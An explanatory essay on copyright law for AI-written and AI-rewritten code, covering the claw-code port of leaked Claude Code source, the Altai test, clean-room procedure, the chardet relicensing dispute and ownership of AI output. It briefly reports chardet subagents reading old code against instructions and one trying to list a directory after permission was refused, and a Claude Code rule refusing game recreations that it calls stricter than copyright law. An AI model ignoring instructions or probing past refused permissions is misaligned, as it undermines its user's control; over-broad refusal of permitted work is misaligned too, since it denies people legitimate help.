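A Rust version, also built by AI agents, soon replaced the Python version as the main program. instructkr's *claw code*, a later edition of the project page, credits an agent called Sisyphus with the model connection, the runtime, the plugin system and a "cleanroom pass", but doesn't explain what the pass involved.

According to Jin's page, the project received 50,000 GitHub stars, which are public bookmarks, within two hours of publication, though some of these may have been for the leaked snapshot. By 11 June it had 193,624 stars and more than 109,000 forks, according to ghtrends' *Treat the README warning as the product boundary* (2026). The project carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code.

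By then its maintainers had stopped presenting it as a serious product. The project page, ultraworkers' *Claw Code*, describes it as "closer to a museum exhibit than a product pitch" and directs people who want a working tool to two other projects. It also says that agents develop and maintain the project without human intervention. The project was still receiving fixes in June.

The page disclaims ownership of the original Claude Code source and any affiliation with Anthropic. Neither disclaimer is a defence to infringement. The project has claimed that independent audits found no proprietary Anthropic code in it. Jenkins replies that this claim is legally untested without a direct comparison with Claude Code.

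### Copying the source into an AI tool

Jin may have infringed before Codex wrote any Python. He had the leaked source on his computer, and Codex had to read at least part of it. Codex uses models on OpenAI's servers, so some of the text presumably went there too. Each stored copy is a reproduction under section 106 of the Copyright Act, even if nobody else sees it.

Text held only in a computer's memory can also count as a copy. In *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993), the Ninth Circuit held that loading a program into memory makes a copy. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that pieces of video held for no more than 1.2 seconds did not last long enough to count as copies. An agent that works on a file for an hour and keeps a log of the session is much closer to *MAI*.

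Anthropic's claim is simplest here because the copy is word for word. Anyone who gives an AI tool the complete source copies every line that people wrote, so nobody has to argue about what survived translation. A defendant would have to rely on fair use. Jenkins also lists section 117 among the provisions Anthropic would have considered, but it offers little help. It lets the owner of a copy of a program make another copy or adaptation that is essential to running the program on a machine, or keep a backup, but Jin was making a port to publish.

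A person could commit this infringement and then publish a lawful program. Someone entitled to copy a program for study could also infringe later by publishing too much of it.

### Why a translation can infringe

The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz expressed the popular view of the published rewrite in a LinkedIn post that Kilo quotes: "Rewriting TypeScript code in Python probably means copyright doesn't apply." He added that AI agents now make such a rewrite trivial.

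Rewriting code in a different programming language does not by itself avoid infringement. A French translation of an English novel may share hardly a word with the original, but it is still a derivative work because the translator has kept the characters, the scenes and the order of events. The same reasoning applies to software. In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), the defendant had produced a version of dental laboratory software for personal computers in a different programming language, and lost.

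Later courts have protected much less of a program's structure than *Whelan* did, but they have not made rewriting a program in another programming language a defence. Gregg and Koustenis write that changing the language does not automatically defeat a finding of similarity, and they regard the status of AI translations as an open question.

Jenkins reaches a similar conclusion with a less convincing argument, that claw-code probably lacks originality and is therefore a derivative work. Whether a work is derivative depends on what its maker took from the earlier one. An AI-written program that contains nothing taken from an earlier work is legally unoriginal because it has no human author, but it is not derivative. The Ninth Circuit held in *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2024) that a program is not derivative merely because it works with another, and that it must incorporate the earlier work,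 literally or otherwise.

A coding agent's system prompt, tool descriptions and messages to the user are English text inside the code, and they work equally well in TypeScript, Python or Rust. An AI told to port a file faithfully is therefore likely to copy them word for word. They are also among the most likely parts of the code to have been written by humans, so an expert comparing claw-code with the leak should look there first.

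Orosz's claim is easier to defend if he means that a rewrite can keep everything that makes the program useful and still avoid infringement, because copyright doesn't protect a program's methods. To separate those methods from protected expression, most courts use some form of the test that the Second Circuit set out in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992).

### The Altai test on a short function

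Altai sold software for running jobs on large computers. After learning that one of its programmers had copied about 30% of a component from Computer Associates, it had other programmers rewrite the component. The court held that the rewrite did not infringe. The court's test has three steps: abstraction, filtration and comparison. Later the same year, the Ninth Circuit called the approach appropriate, though that circuit organizes the comparison in its own way.

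Take an invented function that decides how risky a command is before a coding agent runs it:

```typescript
// Commands are weather. Calm ones pass, windy ones get a warning,
// and nobody sails into a storm without saying so out loud.
function forecast(command: string): Weather {
  const name = command.trim().split(" ")[0];
  if (["rm", "dd"].includes(name)) return "storm";
  if (["mv", "chmod"].includes(name)) return "windy";
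  return "calm";
}
```

An AI ports it to Python:

```python
# Commands are weather. Calm ones pass, windy ones bring a warning,
# and nobody sails into a storm without saying so aloud.
def forecast(command):
    name = command.strip().split(" ")[0]
    if name in ("rm", "dd"):
        return "storm"
    if name in ("mv", "chmod"):
        return "windy"
    return "calm"
```

In the **abstraction** step, the court describes the original code at several levels, from general to particular. The most general level is the code's purpose, to protect users from harmful commands. The second is its method, sorting commands by name into three risk categories. The third is the sequence of steps: isolate the first word, check it against the most dangerous commands, then against the less dangerous ones, and otherwise let it pass. The most particular level is the exact lines, names and comments.

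**Filtration.** At each level, the court removes what copyright does not protect. It first removes the purpose and the three-level method, because they are ideas. Under *Altai*, it also removes whatever efficiency dictates. The code that isolates the first word of a command falls here, because there are few sensible ways to write it. The court removes the names "rm" (delete), "dd" (copy raw data), "mv" (move) and "chmod" (change permissions) because the operating system fixes them. It also removes the trimming and splitting of text, a common technique that anyone may use.

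Only the weather metaphor remains. The programmer could have called the levels high, medium and low, but instead named them after weather and developed the metaphor in a comment. Single words like "storm" are too short for copyright, so any protection depends mostly on the comment. This is very little expression, but probably enough to be original under *Feist*.

**Comparison.** The court asks whether the defendant copied what remains after filtration, which *Altai* calls the "golden nugget", and how important the copied part is to the original program as a whole. The Python port keeps the metaphor and nearly all of the comment. The new syntax makes no difference, since filtration had already removed most of it. But one comment in a program of 512,000 lines is too trivial to support a lawsuit, though several hundred such passages might be enough.

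If the AI had named the function `risk_level`, made it return "high", "medium" and "low", and left out the comment, the program would still treat every command the same way, but nothing protectable would remain from the original. A developer can tell the model in one sentence to keep the behaviour and choose its own names, comments and messages.

The test is harder to apply to a whole program than to nine lines. Claude Code's expression, if it has much, may lie in how thousands of functions fit together, and judges can disagree about the level of abstraction at which structure counts as expression rather than method. According to Jin's page, the port mirrors the original's lists of commands and tools and the names of its main subsystems. This is good evidence of copying, but a court would probably filter out most of those names as functional labels or short phrases.

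### Filtering out code that no human wrote

The answer also depends on who wrote the function. If an engineer typed "sort shell commands by risk" and Claude wrote the comment, including its weather references, the comment has no human author. Under the Copyright Office's approach, nothing would survive filtration, and the Python version could reproduce every word of the original without infringing. If the engineer wrote the comment and Claude wrote the code beneath it, the comment would survive.

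*Altai* did not mention AI-generated material, and courts have yet to apply its test to any. Doing so would be a small step, because judges applying the test already filter out elements in the public domain, and text without an author is likewise unprotected by copyright.

A weak claim to the original therefore makes the claim against the rewrite even weaker. Suppose, using invented percentages, that people wrote 5% of Claude Code and that a court would filter out 80% of that as functional or standard. Only 1% of the program, about 5,000 lines, would be left to compare, and Anthropic would still have to show that claw-code took something from those lines. A complete copy of the leak contains all 5,000, but a rewrite may contain the substance of only a few hundred, or of none.

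An incomplete port to another language is unlikely to infringe a thin copyright in the arrangement of AI-written files, because such a copyright protects only against nearly identical copies.

*SAS Institute v. World Programming*, decided by the Federal Circuit in 2023, shows how much work this could mean for Anthropic. SAS sells statistical software. World Programming, a British company, wrote a program that could run users' SAS scripts and produce similar output. SAS accused it of copying "nonliteral" elements of the software, not its source code. These elements were the input formats that users write and the designs of the resulting tables and charts.

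SAS had registered its copyrights, so they were presumed valid. World Programming then produced evidence that much of the claimed material was unprotectable, including elements from a 1976 version in the public domain. The trial judge held a separate hearing and told SAS to identify which material was still protectable. SAS's expert had not tried to filter out the unprotectable elements, and the judge dismissed the case. The Federal Circuit affirmed 2–1, with Judge Pauline Newman dissenting. The majority held that once a defendant shows that some of the claimed material is unprotectable, the owner must identify which parts are protected.

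If Anthropic sued over claw-code, Jin or the later maintainers could begin by citing Boris Cherny's statements that Claude wrote the code. Anthropic would then have to go through the version history, pick out passages that people wrote, remove the functional parts and show what corresponds to the rest in the Python or Rust. Arguing that the program as a whole is valuable and original would not be enough. A judge in California would not have to follow the Federal Circuit's decision, because it applied the law of the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas. But every copyright plaintiff must prove ownership of the expression at issue, and it is hard to see how Anthropic could do that without a similar exercise.

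### Two rulings on AI output in 2026

A freelance artist sued the publisher Hachette, claiming it had used AI to make derivative versions of his artwork for the covers of Sandra Brown's novels. A federal judge in New York dismissed the case in July 2026 because the artist had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

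The ruling concerned pictures, and the dismissal was not final. Still, it suggests that an owner cannot win by proving only that the defendant used AI to rework a protected original, and must also show that the output contains protected expression from it. Jin's admission that he worked from the leak would establish where claw-code's ideas came from, but Anthropic would still need to compare claw-code with the leaked code to show that protected expression was copied.

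The Ninth Circuit's decision on GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, is more important but concerns a different question. Programmers had published code on GitHub under open-source licences, many of which require anyone who copies the code to keep the author's name and copyright notice. They sued under section 1202(b) of the DMCA, which forbids removing or altering such "copyright management information", and alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code "essentially verbatim" without it.

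On 16 September 2026, the court upheld the dismissal of that claim. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Miller (2026) reasoned that, by the programmers' own allegations, Copilot created new works that had never contained the notices, rather than removing notices from a copy of an existing work. The court declined to consider a separate theory about the "input" side because the programmers had forfeited it.

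The court did not decide whether Copilot's output infringes copyright or whether training on the code was fair use. Apart from the DMCA claim, only two breach-of-contract claims remained in the case. The headline of CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) therefore goes too far in crediting the court with saving AI training. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief on the winning side, is more careful in the article, where it accepts that AI-generated code can still lead to liability and that close similarity may be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice.

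Anthropic therefore could not sue over claw-code just because the Python files lack an Anthropic copyright notice. The same reasoning would not protect someone who deleted the notice from a leaked TypeScript file and reposted the file, because that person removed the notice from an existing copy.

### Fair use of the leaked source

Fair use matters only if someone has copied protected expression. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Freire thinks the defence may well fail for claw-code, because the code was unpublished and leaked, the copying covered nearly all of it, and the result competes with the original. That argument is stronger against the mirrors than against the rewrite, and it does not distinguish the copying Jin did to make the port from whatever expression the port contains.

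The closest precedents for the copying behind the port are about video games. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the game maker Accolade converted the machine code in Sega's cartridges into readable form to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit held that this was fair use because it was the only way to reach the code's unprotected functional elements and Accolade had a legitimate reason to want them. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), the same court allowed Connectix to copy the PlayStation's built-in software repeatedly while developing a program that ran PlayStation games on ordinary computers. The finished program contained none of Sony's code.

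*Connectix* helps Jin because the court treated the company as a legitimate competitor even though it was making a substitute for the console. So competing with Claude Code does not defeat claw-code's defence. It is harder to argue that the copying was necessary. *Sega* excused copying for which there was no alternative, but anyone could already download the compact version of Claude Code and study how it behaved. Jenkins notes that people had partly reverse-engineered it before the leak, though the readable source made the work much faster. If the port carried over protected text, neither case would excuse publishing it.

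Defenders of the published port would cite *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google had copied about 11,500 lines from the Java platform for its Android phones so that programmers could keep using commands they already knew. The Supreme Court held that the copying was fair use. Gregg and Koustenis cite the case as confirming that functional elements of software get narrower protection. That is right about the Court's approach to fair use, but the Court assumed, without deciding, that copyright covered the lines.

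The copied lines were declarations, which name a task and specify how a programmer calls it. Google wrote its own code to carry out the tasks. The Court stressed that declarations are further from the core of copyright than most computer code, and that Google had taken what it needed for programmers "to put their accrued talents to work". Under *Google*, claw-code's defense would therefore be strongest where it keeps the commands that Claude Code users have learned to type, and much weaker where it translates the code that those commands run.

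*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) makes a fair use defence harder. Warhol had based a series of portraits of the musician Prince on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of him, and Warhol's foundation licensed one of them to a magazine. The Supreme Court held that the purpose of that use weighed against fair use, because the photograph and the portrait were both used to illustrate magazine stories about Prince. The Court worried that if adding new expression were enough, little would remain of the owner's right to make derivative works.

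A coding agent in Python has much the same purpose as one in TypeScript, so a change of language looks like the kind of new form that the Court found insufficient in *Warhol*. Under that decision, judges must also consider the particular use, so a teacher who ports one module to show students how agents manage memory has a better fair use argument than a company that sells the port. Claw-code is free, though Jin's page included a request for sponsors.

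There is dispute over how far *Warhol* undercuts the older software cases. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in a brief in the litigation over OpenAI's training that *Warhol* significantly undermines fair use decisions that AI companies rely on. But it distinguishes *Google* and the reverse-engineering cases and does not ask the judge to disregard them. That is sensible, because the *Warhol* Court discussed *Google* with approval.

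Freire's point about the leak is weaker than it looks. Under the Copyright Act, the fact that a work is unpublished does not by itself rule out fair use. It is also doubtful that the source was unpublished, since Anthropic had put it in a public package. In *Google*, the Court was sceptical that a copier's bad faith matters to fair use. Judges may still be reluctant to reward someone who knew that the owner had released the code by mistake.

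The evidence of market harm is mixed. According to ultraworkers, claw-code does not accept a Claude subscription, so users must supply a paid API key for a model. Users who choose Claude therefore still pay Anthropic, but those who connect an OpenAI model do not. Anthropic could argue that it loses subscriptions this way. However, a court should count only losses caused by copying protected expression, and most people who switch would do so because of what the program can do.

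## What a clean room is and whether an AI can work in one

A clean room helps to show that nobody copied, unlike fair use, which excuses copying. Jin applied the term to claw-code within hours of the leak, and developers have since used it for AI rewrites made in quite different ways.

### Independent creation

Copyright stops people from copying a work, but not from arriving at the same work on their own. In 1936 Judge Learned Hand wrote that if a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" by some magic composed it anew, he would be an author and could copyright his poem. A patent owner, by contrast, can stop even someone who made the same invention independently.

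Gregg and Koustenis explain that a copyright owner therefore has to prove both that the defendant actually copied and that the result is substantially similar to the original's protectable expression. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so owners usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are too alike for coincidence. Proof of independent creation defeats the inference of copying, and the claim then fails however alike the works are. Suppose two programmers each write a function that reads the same file format, and 28 of the 30 lines match. If the second programmer took nothing from the first one's code, directly or indirectly, the second function does not infringe.

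A person can infringe a copyright while honestly believing they did not copy. In 1976 a federal court held that George Harrison had infringed the copyright in the Chiffons' song "He's So Fine" by subconsciously copying it in "My Sweet Lord". A programmer who has studied a program closely runs the same risk when writing a competing one.

### The procedure and its history

The classic procedure has four steps:

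1. One team studies the original program and writes a description of what it does, leaving out how the code expresses it.
2. Someone outside both teams, often a lawyer, checks the description for wording or structure that the task does not require.
3. A second team, whose members have never seen the original code, writes the new program from the description alone. Its questions to the first team go through the reviewer in writing.
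4. Everyone keeps dated records of who saw what, and of each draft of the description and the code.

Phoenix Technologies used this method in 1984 to clone the IBM PC's BIOS, the built-in software that starts the computer. IBM had printed the BIOS source code in a technical manual, so almost any programmer in the industry might have read it. Phoenix needed to show that its own programmer had not read it, and reportedly chose one whose experience was with another company's chips. IBM did not sue Phoenix, so no court ruled on the method.

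A federal judge in California considered a clean room in *NEC v. Intel* (1989). Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the lowest level of instructions inside a processor, and an NEC engineer had studied Intel's. NEC hadn't made its product in a clean room, but it set one up for the lawsuit as a control experiment. An outside engineer wrote microcode for the same job without seeing Intel's version, and the result resembled Intel's in many of the same places as NEC's product did. The judge took this as strong evidence that the hardware and the required instructions had forced those similarities.

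In *Altai*, the company began its rewrite after Computer Associates sued. It locked away the old code, excluded the employee who had copied, and assigned eight programmers who had not worked on the earlier version. Altai still had to pay about $364,000 for the earlier copying. The appeals court assumed that Altai had access to the original, but ruled for it on the rewrite because the new code was not substantially similar. The precautions mattered to that ruling only to the extent that they may have helped make the new code different.

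The Copyright Act does not mention clean rooms. Gregg and Koustenis call the "clean room defense" shorthand for an argument about independent creation, and warn that it will not help if the finished program still contains protected expression. A program that copies no protected expression does not infringe, even if the clean room procedure was careless.

### Where claw-code departs from the procedure

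instructkr's project page describes one continuous session, which ran from reading the structure of the original harness to producing a working Python program with tests. It mentions no written description between the leaked code and the port, and nobody who checked one. Jin did have several agents review the work in parallel, but a clean-room reviewer has to act before the coding starts, while there is still time to remove the original's expression from the description.

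The most serious departure is from the third step, because the same developer and the same set of agents studied the original and wrote the replacement. Gregg and Koustenis think it doesn't matter whether Jin personally read the code line by line, because the AI tool had the source as its input. They are right, since the tool generated most of the new program's wording. The testing also relied on the leak, because the parity audit compared the port with an archive of the leaked files. A clean-room team would have tested the program against the description or the behaviour of the product Anthropic sells.

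The page has two screenshots of the agents at work, and the repository has a commit history. Full logs of the Codex sessions, if Jin kept them, would be a much more useful record because they would show which leaked files the agents opened before writing each part.

Claw-code was therefore not a clean-room rewrite in the usual sense. If a distinctive passage in it matched the original, Jin would have almost no chance of persuading a court that the match was a coincidence. He could still win, but only if a comparison of the two programs showed that the port contains nothing protectable from the original.

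A lone developer with an AI tool can do better than this by working without the original source code. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes ArtCraft, a free suite that includes substitutes for seven Adobe programs. Its developer, Brandon Thomas, reportedly made them with help from Claude Opus 5.5. The project calls them clean-room reimplementations, built from public specifications and from observing how Adobe's software works. Its image editor, for instance, uses Adobe's published specification for the PSD file format. Guadamuz cautions that nobody outside the project yet knows how much of the code Claude generated. But if the project's account is accurate, the lack of a second team matters little, because neither Thomas nor Claude worked from Adobe's code.

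### The chardet dispute

Four weeks before the Claude Code leak, a dispute began over another AI rewrite, this one of chardet, made with Claude. Chardet is a Python library that detects which character encoding a text uses, and it gets more than 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by porting code from Mozilla and released it under the LGPL, an open-source licence that requires modified versions to stay under the same terms. Python's standard library accepts only more permissive licences, so it could not include chardet.

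Dan Blanchard, who has maintained chardet since 2012, wanted to remove that obstacle and make the program faster. In late February 2026 he started an empty repository, told Claude not to use the old code, and had a rewrite in five days. He released it in early March as version 7.0.0, under the permissive MIT licence.

Pilgrim objected on 4 March. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, quotes his argument that calling the new version a complete rewrite made no difference, because the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the original. Blanchard conceded that the separation of a traditional clean room "did not exist here". But he argued that a clean room is only a means of making sure the new code is not a derivative work, and that he could show it was not one by measuring the code.

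The LGPL binds only people who need its permission. If version 7.0.0 contains no protected expression from the old versions, Blanchard could license it as he liked. People wrote the old chardet, so the dispute is only about copying and doesn't involve the doubt about authorship that Anthropic faces.

Blanchard's main measurement compared version 7.0.0 with 6.0.0 using JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names and formatting. The maximum similarity was 1.30% and the average was 0.04%. JPlag matched three short passages: some import statements, the setup of a command-line tool, and a list of language codes that happened to resemble an unrelated block.

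The average is much less informative than the maximum. Between versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 the average was 3.3%, although Blanchard says that the detection code carried over unchanged and that 6.0.0 was still a derivative. The average was low because he had added so much other material that the old code was a small share of the total. The maximum for that pair was 80%, and it was higher for every earlier pair of consecutive releases except one.

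Blanchard also reports that the version history credits Pilgrim with 1,207 lines of 6.0.0 and none of 7.0.0. But it credits all 3,931 lines of 7.0.0 to Blanchard, who has said he wrote none of the code by hand. So although the history is useful for finding copied lines, it doesn't reliably show who wrote the new ones.

Low similarity scores do not prove that the new code is independent of the old. Corbet (2026) points out in *The relicensing of chardet* that a translation of chardet into the programming language Lisp would also score very low, yet most people would agree that it derived from the original. Blanchard's better argument is that he changed the design, which a translation would have kept. The old program ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping its own running score. The new one passes the text through twelve stages in sequence, and each stage either gives an answer or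 narrows the list of candidates.

Blanchard later published the session transcripts, which show that Claude saw more of the old code than his first account suggested. In his summary, he says that subagents, the helpers to which Claude delegates tasks, read old source code in three sessions despite his instructions. But his log shows that he had himself directed Claude to three of the old files, because he had written all or most of them. Claude saw the most old code on 27 February, when subagents, without being asked, read all 567 lines of the file that coordinated the old detectors. Claude had finished the new detection engine two days earlier, so the engine cannot have come from that reading, but the compatibility code Claude wrote afterwards could have.

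Nobody has publicly identified protected expression from the old versions in the new one. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current LGPL, made this point on the legal mailing list of Fedora, a Linux distribution, in a discussion that Beasley (2026) started. He said he was not persuaded that version 7.0.0 is a derivative work. Meeker, an open-source lawyer, writes in *The Chardet Controversy* that Fontana's reading of copyright law is probably right.

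Fontana questioned the use of the MIT licence on code that an AI had apparently written almost entirely and that might have no copyright. Blanchard responded by switching to 0BSD, which does not require attribution. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) extends the change to all earlier 7.x releases.

Distributors have been more cautious than the lawyers. In July, Anavi (2026) proposed in *python3-chardet* that the Yocto Project, which provides tools for building Linux systems for devices, upgrade to version 7. The maintainers rejected the proposal because of the licence controversy, citing a May note that Debian and Fedora were also avoiding version 7. There is no public report of a lawsuit, and the new licence remains in place.

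Blanchard is in a much stronger position than Jin. He tried to keep the old code away from Claude, published a record of where he failed, and measured the result, whereas Jin's agents started from the leaked program.

### When one model describes the program and another writes it

Critics of the chardet rewrite fear that people will use AI to imitate the two-team procedure with little effort. One AI session would read the original program and describe what it does, and a fresh session would write a new program from the description. They worry that anyone could then get around a licence, or copy a leaked program, in an afternoon.

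AI suits the procedure in one respect because a new session starts without the text that an earlier one processed, whereas people cannot forget code they have read. Even the same model could therefore write the specification in one session and reimplement the program in another. Meeker describes the AI as "a neutral actor" that can stand between the person who writes the specification and the person who reimplements the program.

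That is too generous unless something prevents the coding session from reaching the original. On the first day of the chardet rewrite, a subagent tried to list every file in Blanchard's copy of the old code. When he refused permission, it tried to list the directory that contained the copy. The attempts stopped only after Blanchard moved the new project to a different location. Running the session on a machine with no copy of the original and no internet connection is therefore a much stronger barrier than telling it not to look.

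A complete log of the coding session would do much to settle such a case. It would have to include every prompt and every file, web page and stored memory that the session opened. The prompts matter because a person who has read the original could pass on its expression while correcting the output. If the log contained only ordinary instructions and a clean description, the owner would find it very hard to prove copying in the finished program. The first session would still have copied the source to read it, which may be a separate infringement.

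### When the model trained on the original

A session log does not show what a model learned in training, so Blanchard had Claude describe chardet from memory, without files or web searches. Claude reproduced much of the design, including the tables the old program used to check whether byte sequences were valid. But it got the class hierarchy wrong, left out several detectors, gave a wrong formula for one confidence score, and invented names for three states that have only numbers in the real code.

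Blanchard concludes that the model could not reliably reconstruct the source code from training. His test supports this for the program as a whole but is weaker evidence about individual passages, because a model can get the overall design wrong and still have memorized twenty lines that appeared in many copies online.

No court has yet decided how training affects a claim about AI-written code. The closest analogy is probably the case of George Harrison, who had heard the earlier song and did not realize he was using it. If courts followed that analogy, the owner could use training on the original as evidence of access, but would still have to show that the output contains protected expression.

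The model developer's records could show whether the original was in the training data. An expert could then look for matches that the task does not explain, such as the same joke in a comment or the same misspelled name. NEC's experiment suggests also having a model trained before the original became public write a program from the same description. Similarities that also appeared in that program would probably come from the task, while those found only in the program by the model trained on the original would more likely come from memorization.

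Blanchard did something similar when he compared chardet 7 with Firefox's, Google's and IBM's detectors and found that they all used the same core techniques. This is good evidence that they are common solutions to the problem. But the comparison is an imperfect control, because IBM's detector drew on the same Mozilla research paper as chardet, and it provides little evidence about particular passages.

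Whether a model could have learned Claude Code's source in training depends on when it was trained. The readable source of version 2.1.88 became public on 31 March 2026, so the model that Jin used that night cannot have learned it in training. It may have learned older code that people had extracted from the first releases and posted on GitHub in 2025. Models trained since the leak may have learned the whole program from the copies, so a developer who uses one for a rewrite today would find it harder than Jin to show that the model had not already learned the source.

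### When the description carries over the structure

Screening the second team or model achieves little if the description contains the original's expression. The sentence "The agent asks for permission before it runs a command that deletes files" describes behaviour, but a document that lists the original's forty functions in order, with their names and the text of every message, contains much of the original's expression. A coder who follows that document copies the original without having seen it, just as someone who translates a French edition of an English novel into German copies the English novel.

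The description is the main evidence, so a developer who has not kept it is at a serious disadvantage. An expert would compare the description with the original program and mark each item that the task or compatibility requires. Items that an observer could learn by running the original are also less suspicious, though on-screen text can be protected. The court would then apply the *Altai* test to the remaining structure and ask whether the new program contains it. For Claude Code, the court would also have to ask whether a person or Claude devised that structure.

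Blanchard's initial description of chardet was a list of requirements he typed on his phone. They were almost entirely functional, and included keeping the same public commands, running fast and needing no other libraries. But he later told Claude to match how version 6.0.0 sorted encodings into eras, which was a matter of judgment. Blanchard had made those judgments himself, so this is less of a problem for him than it would be for a stranger.

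Claw-code's Python version would be a poor description to base a second rewrite on, because it follows the original's names and lists so closely. Agents that wrote a Rust version from it would receive any protected expression it contained, even if they never opened the TypeScript.

### Anthropic's limits on recreating games

Anthropic has itself restricted one kind of AI recreation, the copying of existing games. In late October 2026, developers began to report that Claude Code was refusing to work on games. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) describes a developer who makes digital versions of board wargames for clients and who objected that the rule did not distinguish piracy from commissioned work.

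Addy Osmani, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt for Opus 5.5 because its usage policy forbids using Claude to infringe intellectual property. GamesRadar+'s *Amid Steam's battle with AI clones, Claude stops users from "recreating" games* reported that the rule barred "a recreation of a specific existing game", even a renamed one, but allowed original games and games in an existing genre. On 5 November, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* reported that Anthropic had revised the rule after complaints, so that Claude offers to build an original game in the same genre instead.

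The original rule was stricter than copyright law. Copyright does not cover the rules of a game, so a developer may recreate how a game plays if the code, text and artwork are new. A refusal by Claude Code is therefore not evidence that the project would infringe.

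## Who owns code that an AI generated or rewrote

Code that an AI generated or rewrote can have no owner, even if it doesn't infringe anyone's copyright. Copyright begins with a human author, so anyone who claims to own a program, such as an employer or a buyer, has to trace the claim back to one. The possible owners of AI-generated code are the person who wrote the prompts, that person's employer, the company that made the AI tool and, for a rewrite, the owner of the original program.

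### The person who wrote the prompts

Copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, so a person who prompts a model does not have to take any formal step to become an owner. But the person must have contributed expression. Paying for a subscription does not meet that requirement, and under the Copyright Office's approach, ordinary prompts do not either.

Someone who does contribute expression to a program may own less of it when working with Claude than with a human colleague. Under section 201(a), in the U.S. Copyright Office's text of the Act, joint authors co-own the copyright in their work. If two freelance programmers are joint authors of a program, both own a share of the whole, even if one wrote 5% of the code and the other 95%. Claude cannot be a joint author because, as the D.C. Circuit pointed out, joint authors must intend to merge their contributions, and machines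 "do not intend anything". A freelancer who writes 5% of a program and has Claude write the rest therefore owns the 5%, and perhaps a thin copyright in the arrangement.

### Why an employer can own only what people wrote

Employers normally own their employees' code automatically, as work made for hire. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Work Made for Hire* defines the term to include commissioned works, but only for certain uses and only if both sides sign an agreement that the work is made for hire. A company that hires a freelance programmer therefore usually needs a signed transfer of the copyright. Many employment contracts include a similar transfer to cover anything that might not count as work made for hire.

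All of these arrangements require an existing copyright. The district court in *Thaler* said that the work-made-for-hire provision presupposes "that an interest exists to be claimed". If an engineer makes a one-sentence request and merges the 180 lines Claude returns unchanged, the engineer has no copyright in those lines, so the employer gets none, however broad the contract is.

Thaler argued unsuccessfully that the machine was an employee, and the Copyright Office's Review Board objected that he had no contract with it. A transfer of copyright from the machine would also fail, because section 204(a) requires the owner's signature and a machine has no legal capacity to sign.

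*Human and Nonhuman Authorship in Thaler v. Perlmutter*, an article from Emory's law school, criticizes the D.C. Circuit for stressing that an employer is only "considered the author", a distinction the article calls a "minor linguistic wrinkle". The Copyright Act has special rules on duration, termination and transfer for corporate authors, so provisions on those subjects cannot by themselves show that every author is human. That is a fair objection to the court's argument from lifespans and heirs, but it does little to help an employer, because a company's authorship still depends on an employee having prepared the work. The article also accepts that the human authorship requirement survives.

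Evren lists as settled law that the work-for-hire doctrine applies "regardless of how code was generated". This is true of who owns any copyright in the code, but the doctrine does not establish that a copyright exists. Evren also describes a developer in San Francisco who used Claude Code at work and, in his own time, for a fitness app. His employer claimed ownership of the app, arguing that Claude had access to open work files and its output was therefore derived from them. Evren rightly rejects this argument. Having a file open does not make the output a derivative work unless the output takes expression from that file.

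A contract could still cause the developer trouble. Some clauses cover any software made with "company-licensed tools", and an employer could enforce a promise to hand over files even if nobody has a copyright in them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI assign to their users

The maker of an AI tool could claim to own its output by arguing that building the model amounts to writing what the model produces. Thaler raised a version of this argument, but too late for the court to rule on it. The argument looks weak for a general-purpose model like Claude, because the people who trained it did not choose the wording of any customer's program.

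Anthropic and OpenAI give up whatever claim they have to the output. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* state that the customer "owns its Outputs" and assign Anthropic's "right, title and interest (if any)" in them to the customer. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and OpenAI's *Business terms* also include the qualification "if any".

The assignment passes on whatever rights Anthropic has in the output without promising that it has any, and Anthropic's consumer terms expressly disclaim any warranty of title. If the output has no human author, Anthropic has no copyright to assign and the customer receives none. Both sets of Anthropic's terms also make the assignment conditional on the user's compliance, so a user who breaches them may not receive any rights Anthropic does have.

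The ownership clauses also bind only Anthropic and its customer. They stop Anthropic from claiming a customer's program, but they do not stop a competitor who finds the program online from copying it. *AI-developed software*, an article by the Italian law firm Canella Camaiora, makes the same distinction between owning an output under the terms of service and having an exclusive right in it.

OpenAI warns that other users may receive similar output, which its assignment of rights to one user does not cover. If two customers ask for a function that limits how often a program can be called, and both receive the same 40 lines, OpenAI treats each as the owner of its own output. Neither can use its contract with OpenAI to stop the other from selling the code.

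When Anthropic's engineers build Claude Code with Claude, Anthropic is both the toolmaker and the user, so nobody else can claim Claude Code as the maker of the tool. Anthropic could also point out that the D.C. Circuit described the author as the person who created, operated or used the AI, and that Anthropic's staff did all three. But filling both roles does not supply the human expression that copyright requires, because the staff who trained the model did not write the functions it generated, and the engineer who asked for them may not have either.

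### Who owns a rewrite

The owner of the original program keeps the copyright in any of its expression that survives in a rewrite, but this does not make them the owner of the new material. Section 103(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* limits the copyright in a derivative work to what its author contributed, and the owner of the original would need a transfer to acquire those additions. So even if claw-code infringes, Anthropic does not automatically own the new Python or Rust code.

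The person who rewrote the code may not own the additions either. Under section 103(a), copyright does not extend to "any part of the work" that uses protected material unlawfully. The House committee wanted to prevent infringers from using copyright to profit from their unlawful acts.

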